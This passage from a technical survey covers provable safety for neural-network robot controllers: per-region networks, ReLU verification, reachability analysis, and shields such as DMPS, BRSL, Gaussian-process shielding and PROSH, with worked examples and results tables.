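| 2–3 m | 1.5 to 3 m | 3 to 4.5 m | Reverse |
| 3–4 m | 4 to 5.5 m | 5.5 to 7 m | None |

The last section is unsafe because no command there can stop the boat from going over the weir. Going forwards from the second section could take the boat into the last section, so the method rules this out too, even though the boat would not go over the weir at once. If the trained network reverses by only 0.3 metres in the second section, step 5 adjusts this to 0.5 metres.

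In general, step 5 changes only the weights of the output layer. The earlier layers determine the regions, so $K$ and $b$ depend linearly on the output weights, and the adjustment is a linear program. It minimises an upper bound on the largest change in the network's commands.

The proof is by induction. Every step takes the vehicle from one safe box to another, so it never reaches an obstacle. This holds however badly the training went, so local optima and sampled estimates do not undermine it. The proof requires the sets in step 2 to contain the vehicle's true next state, so it depends on the model of the dynamics. It also covers only the time steps themselves, not the motion between them. With the 0.1-second steps used in the simulations, a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second would move a metre between checks, and an engineer would have to enlarge the obstacles to allow for this.

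Nothing comparable guarantees that the vehicle reaches its goal. Sun and Shoukry choose the group that lets the vehicle make progress from the largest part of each box, but arrival still depends on the training. An engineer has to verify separately that the vehicle arrives and retrain the small networks that fail.

The simulations applied the method to a wheeled robot with three state variables: two for position and one for heading. One workspace was divided into 552 boxes and another into 904, with 160 controller groups, and each small network had four hidden neurons. The whole process took about 16 minutes for the first workspace and 26 for the second on an ordinary processor. All the runs shown avoided the obstacles and reached the goal, including some that started close to an obstacle or heading towards one. A small real car also drove several laps of a track without a violation. The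 car's model included a limited disturbance to allow for errors in the model.

The number of state variables is the main obstacle to larger systems. In a test on a simple linear system, each extra variable was divided in two, which doubled the number of boxes. With ten variables there were 17,664 boxes, and the analysis took 2.8 hours. Going from eight to ten variables made the slowest step about 19 times longer, so at that rate 12 variables would take about two days. Dividing a variable in two is also coarse. Dividing each of ten variables into ten would give 10 billion boxes, and a planner that takes in camera images has far more than ten inputs.

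A finer grid takes a lot of computing time even for the wheeled robot. Sun and Shoukry write that computing time grows linearly with the number of boxes, but their measurements show this only for the time spent computing reachable sets. When they doubled the number of boxes, the time needed to work out which boxes lead to which others about quadrupled, from 82 to 333 seconds.

### Verifying the finished network

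Verification leaves the training alone and asks whether one particular network keeps a property. Suppose a robot is $d$ metres from a wall and a network with one ReLU neuron commands its speed towards the wall:

$$u = 3 - \max(0,\ 4 - d).$$

An engineer wants to prove that the robot never moves towards the wall when it is within a metre of the wall. For $d$ between 0 and 1, the neuron's input $4 - d$ is always positive, so $u = d - 1$, which is never above zero. This proves the property for every distance in this range, which no finite number of tests could do.

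For $d$ between 3 and 5, the neuron's input can be positive or negative, and a constraint solver has to check both cases. With $n$ such neurons, there are up to $2^n$ cases. Solvers avoid most of them by showing that many neurons cannot switch within the given range, but the worst case still grows exponentially. The largest imitation-trained network in Sun and Shoukry's comparison had 384 hidden neurons, which allows about $10^{115}$ cases. A local network with four hidden neurons has at most 16, and the roughly 400 local networks in the first workspace have at most about 6,400 in total. This is a practical reason to think about verification before training starts.

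A solver can check a single decision without a model of the world, but a collision usually results from many decisions. To cover a whole run, an engineer computes the set of states that the system could reach after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set for each later step. If none of the sets touches an obstacle, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

Errors in these sets can accumulate. Suppose the robot above starts between 1 and 2 metres from the wall and updates its speed every half-second, so that its next distance is $d - 0.5u$. After two steps its true distance is between 1 and 1.25 metres. A simple method that treats $d$ and $u$ as independent gives a range of 0 to 2.25 metres, because it allows for a robot that is close to the wall but moves as fast as one further away. This range includes 0, so the method cannot rule out a collision even though the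 robot is safe. Better methods keep track of how the command depends on the distance, but they need more computation.

Larger networks and higher-dimensional states both make verification harder. The Turtlebot networks that Amir and colleagues verified had nine inputs, whereas a one-megapixel colour image has three million. Training a network to have a low Lipschitz constant can make verification easier, because nearby states then spread apart less and the reachable sets stay smaller.

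### A proof that does not depend on the network

Engineers can avoid analysing the network if a simpler mechanism checks each action before the system carries it out. The usual design has a backup controller, such as one that brakes to a stop. The mechanism allows an action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. If the system starts in a state where the backup works, it remains in such a state whatever the network outputs.

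Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that must stop before a point $e$ on the track. The train is at position $x$ with speed $v$, can accelerate at rate $A$ or brake at rate $B$, and makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds. It may accelerate only if

$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B} \le e.$$

The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for $T$ seconds and then braked. At 20 metres per second, with $A$ and $B$ both 1 metre per second squared and $T$ equal to 1 second, the train needs 241 metres of clear track. A proof assistant can confirm that this rule keeps the train safe forever, and a learned planner can then drive the train in any way the rule allows.

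The rule requires a known braking rate. If engineers are unsure of it, they have to assume weak brakes, and the train will slow down earlier than necessary. Feng and colleagues let the safeguard improve its estimate from measurements. A train travelling at 20 m/s needs 286 metres to stop if the guaranteed braking rate is 0.7 m/s², but only 215 metres if measurements raise that rate to 0.93 m/s². Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

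An expert has to write the model and prove the rule, but the assumptions are about brakes and track gradients, which engineers can measure. Feng and colleagues criticise safeguards based on Gaussian processes because they lack end-to-end guarantees under assumptions that are easy to validate. This is consistent with the earlier finding that engineers rarely know the required RKHS norm.

### Planning a way out

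A rule like the one for the train is hard to derive for a robot among moving obstacles. *Model predictive shielding* instead simulates taking the proposed action and then switching to the backup controller. If the simulated robot comes safely to rest, the real robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The guarantee is as strong as the train's but requires an exact, deterministic model.

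A backup that only brakes can prevent the robot from finishing its task. For example, if the robot has to pass through a gap in a rotating wall, the backup may stop it at the gap each time. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (DMPS; Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) adds a planner that searches five steps ahead for a better recovery. The planner considers only states from which the backup could still stop the robot, and uses the network's estimate of the reward beyond the fifth step. If the search finds nothing, the original backup takes over, so a poor search or a badly trained network cannot make the robot unsafe.

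Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited search, the reward lost through imperfect recoveries is at most proportional to $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of steps planned. This bound is weak for short plans, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $n = 5$ the factor is still 0.95.

DMPS was compared with other methods on 13 simulated tasks, eight of which had moving obstacles. The table gives averages over those eight, calculated from the results for each task. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a multiplier on cost, and TD3 here has a penalty for unsafe steps.

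| Method | Interventions per episode | Violations per episode | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPS | 21.3 | None, by the proof | 11.9 |
| Shielding with the ordinary backup | 90.4 | None, by the proof | 7.3 |
| CPO | No shield | 4.0 | −9.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | No shield | 7.0 | −5.2 |
| TD3 with a penalty | No shield | 0.7 | −3.8 |

Banerjee and colleagues attribute the negative returns to the harsh penalties for violations, which taught the unshielded planners to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. The comparison favours the shields, because they could simulate the moving walls exactly while the other methods had to learn from experience. On one of the easier tasks with fixed obstacles, CPO earned 33.0 and DMPS 20.2, although CPO averaged 0.9 violations per episode.

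The planner took an average of 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened. A car travelling at 10 metres per second would cover 4 metres in that time. Banerjee and colleagues point out that faster code would help, but confirm that the computation grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps planned.

### Reachable sets from data

Engineers who have no model of a robot can try to use recordings of its movements instead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) recorded 500 time steps in which each robot received random commands in an empty space. Their safeguard, BRSL, fits a linear model to these data around the robot's current state. It then enlarges the predicted set of next states to allow for noise, errors in the linear fit, and movements absent from the data.

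The allowance for missing data is $L\delta/2$ on each side, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and $\delta$ is an upper bound on the distance between neighbouring data points. With $L = 2$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this adds 0.1 at every step, or 0.8 over an eight-step plan if the fitted model neither shrinks nor magnifies earlier errors.

If the set for any step of the plan touches an obstacle, BRSL adjusts the planned actions to move the set away. A plan passes only if it ends with the robot stopped. If BRSL cannot find such a plan in time, the robot continues with the last plan that passed.

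Selim and colleagues tested four simulated robots. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, including runs with the earlier safety layer of Dalal and colleagues and runs with the same learning algorithm but no safeguard.

| Robot | BRSL | Dalal's safety layer | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtlebot | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Quadrotor | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Point mass | 0 | 0 | 11.4 |
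| Six-rotor drone in wind | 0 | 7 | 63 |

BRSL took between 30 and 72 milliseconds per step on average, fast enough for robots that make ten decisions a second. With BRSL, the Turtlebot reached its goal in 57% of runs, compared with 42% without a safeguard. Since it never collided with BRSL, it must have run out of time in the other 43%.

The theorem guarantees safety at all times, but it assumes fixed obstacles, perfect perception, limited noise, and valid values of $L$ and $\delta$. Selim and colleagues estimate $L$ from the recorded data, and this estimate can miss a sharp change between data points. If the commands and relevant state variables have six dimensions in total, an evenly spaced grid of 500 points has fewer than three points along each dimension. They found 500 steps sufficient in their tests and leave the question of how much data a guarantee needs to future work. The zero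 collision rates are encouraging, but they do not show that the theorem's assumptions hold.

### A shield with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) learns the dynamics while the planner trains. The method starts with a linear backup controller and a set of states in which this controller can keep the system forever. Before each action, a shield uses Gaussian processes to predict the regions the system could occupy over the next $N$ steps if the backup controller took over after that action. The shield allows the action only if all the predicted regions stay within the safe states and the last one lies inside the backup controller's set.

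The guarantee adds up the risk at each step. In a test with a hopping robot, the permitted risk was 1 in 10,000 per step, so the total risk over 1,000 steps was at most 10%. The proof assumes well-calibrated Gaussian processes and predictions that are close to a normal distribution. The stated bound may also be too low. The size of each region comes from the normal distribution of a single variable, so it limits the risk of crossing one flat boundary at one moment. With four boundaries and ten predicted steps, the risk could be up to 40 times larger, which the bound does not appear to include.

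Calculating the regions directly avoids a great deal of simulation. To check a risk of 1 in 100,000 with 99% confidence by sampling, a shield would need about 460,000 simulated runs per action. (Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, but their formula gives the larger number.)

At the end of training, the shielded system was safe in all test runs in each of ten tasks. CPO was safe in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and PPO-Lagrangian was never safe in four of the tasks. But the shield caused some violations early in training, before it had enough data to calibrate the model. It also reduced the return in some tasks. When a cart had to balance a pole while moving at a target speed, the shielded planner got a return of 31. PPO-Lagrangian got 171 and was safe in 81% of runs.

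On the hopping robot, which has 11 observed variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controlled the robot throughout and the learned planner contributed nothing. The robot stayed upright and earned the maximum reward for doing so. To design this backup, Goodall and Belardinelli used a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, which would not be available for a robot whose dynamics were unknown.

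### A guarantee about the average

PROSH, by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, needs no backup designed in advance because its cost critic learns which actions are safest. However, its guarantee covers only the expected cost. Suppose the remaining budget is 5, the planner's proposed actions have an expected cost of 8, and the safest action has an expected cost of 2. Ignoring discounting, PROSH takes the safest action half the time, which brings the expected cost down to 5.

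If the critic's estimates are wrong by at most $\Delta$ in every state, the expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $d$ is the initial budget and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for cost. (The initial budget must also be large enough for the safest action, according to the critic.) With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which would double a budget of 10. To limit the excess to 1, the critic would have to be accurate to within 0.005 everywhere. The constant varies between statements of the result in the paper, but every version grows in the same way as $\gamma_c$ approaches 1.

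Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested PROSH on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs for each. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training in two tasks where robots had to run or hop without going too fast. In two others, where robots had to circle inside a boundary, it stayed within the limit after a few steps. Costs in the two goal-reaching tasks were close enough to the limit that normal variation between runs could push them over it. Another method, PPO-Saute, was safer in these two tasks but earned almost no reward. PROSH is therefore a good compromise when a limit on average cost is acceptable, but even a perfect critic would not rule out a collision in a particular run.

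### What training adds to a safeguard

Training determines how useful a safeguarded system is. In DMPS, the network receives a large penalty whenever its action triggers the shield, and also learns from the planner's recoveries. In the hardest tasks, interventions fell steadily during training. With the ordinary backup, they often rose, because the network learned to head straight for the goal and the backup kept stopping it.

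A valid shield also makes the size of the penalty much less important, because a penalty that is too small leads to more interruptions but no violations. BRSL also penalises the planner for proposing unsafe actions, but its theorem holds whether or not the planner learns from the penalty.

Training this way does not replace the safeguard. Goodall and Belardinelli ended simulated runs at the first unsafe step, so the planner received no further reward, but the trained planner was still unsafe without its shield. Sun and Shoukry's method needs no safeguard at run time, but it too works better if training takes the restriction into account. They train each network on examples that already satisfy the restriction, or reward it for actions that do. The final adjustment to the weights is then usually very small, and in the simulations a single adjustment at the end was enough.

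Most of these proofs require a dynamics model, which language-model agents lack because nobody can reliably bound how websites, software and people will respond to an agent's actions. In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) should cover containment and monitoring as well as alignment training.
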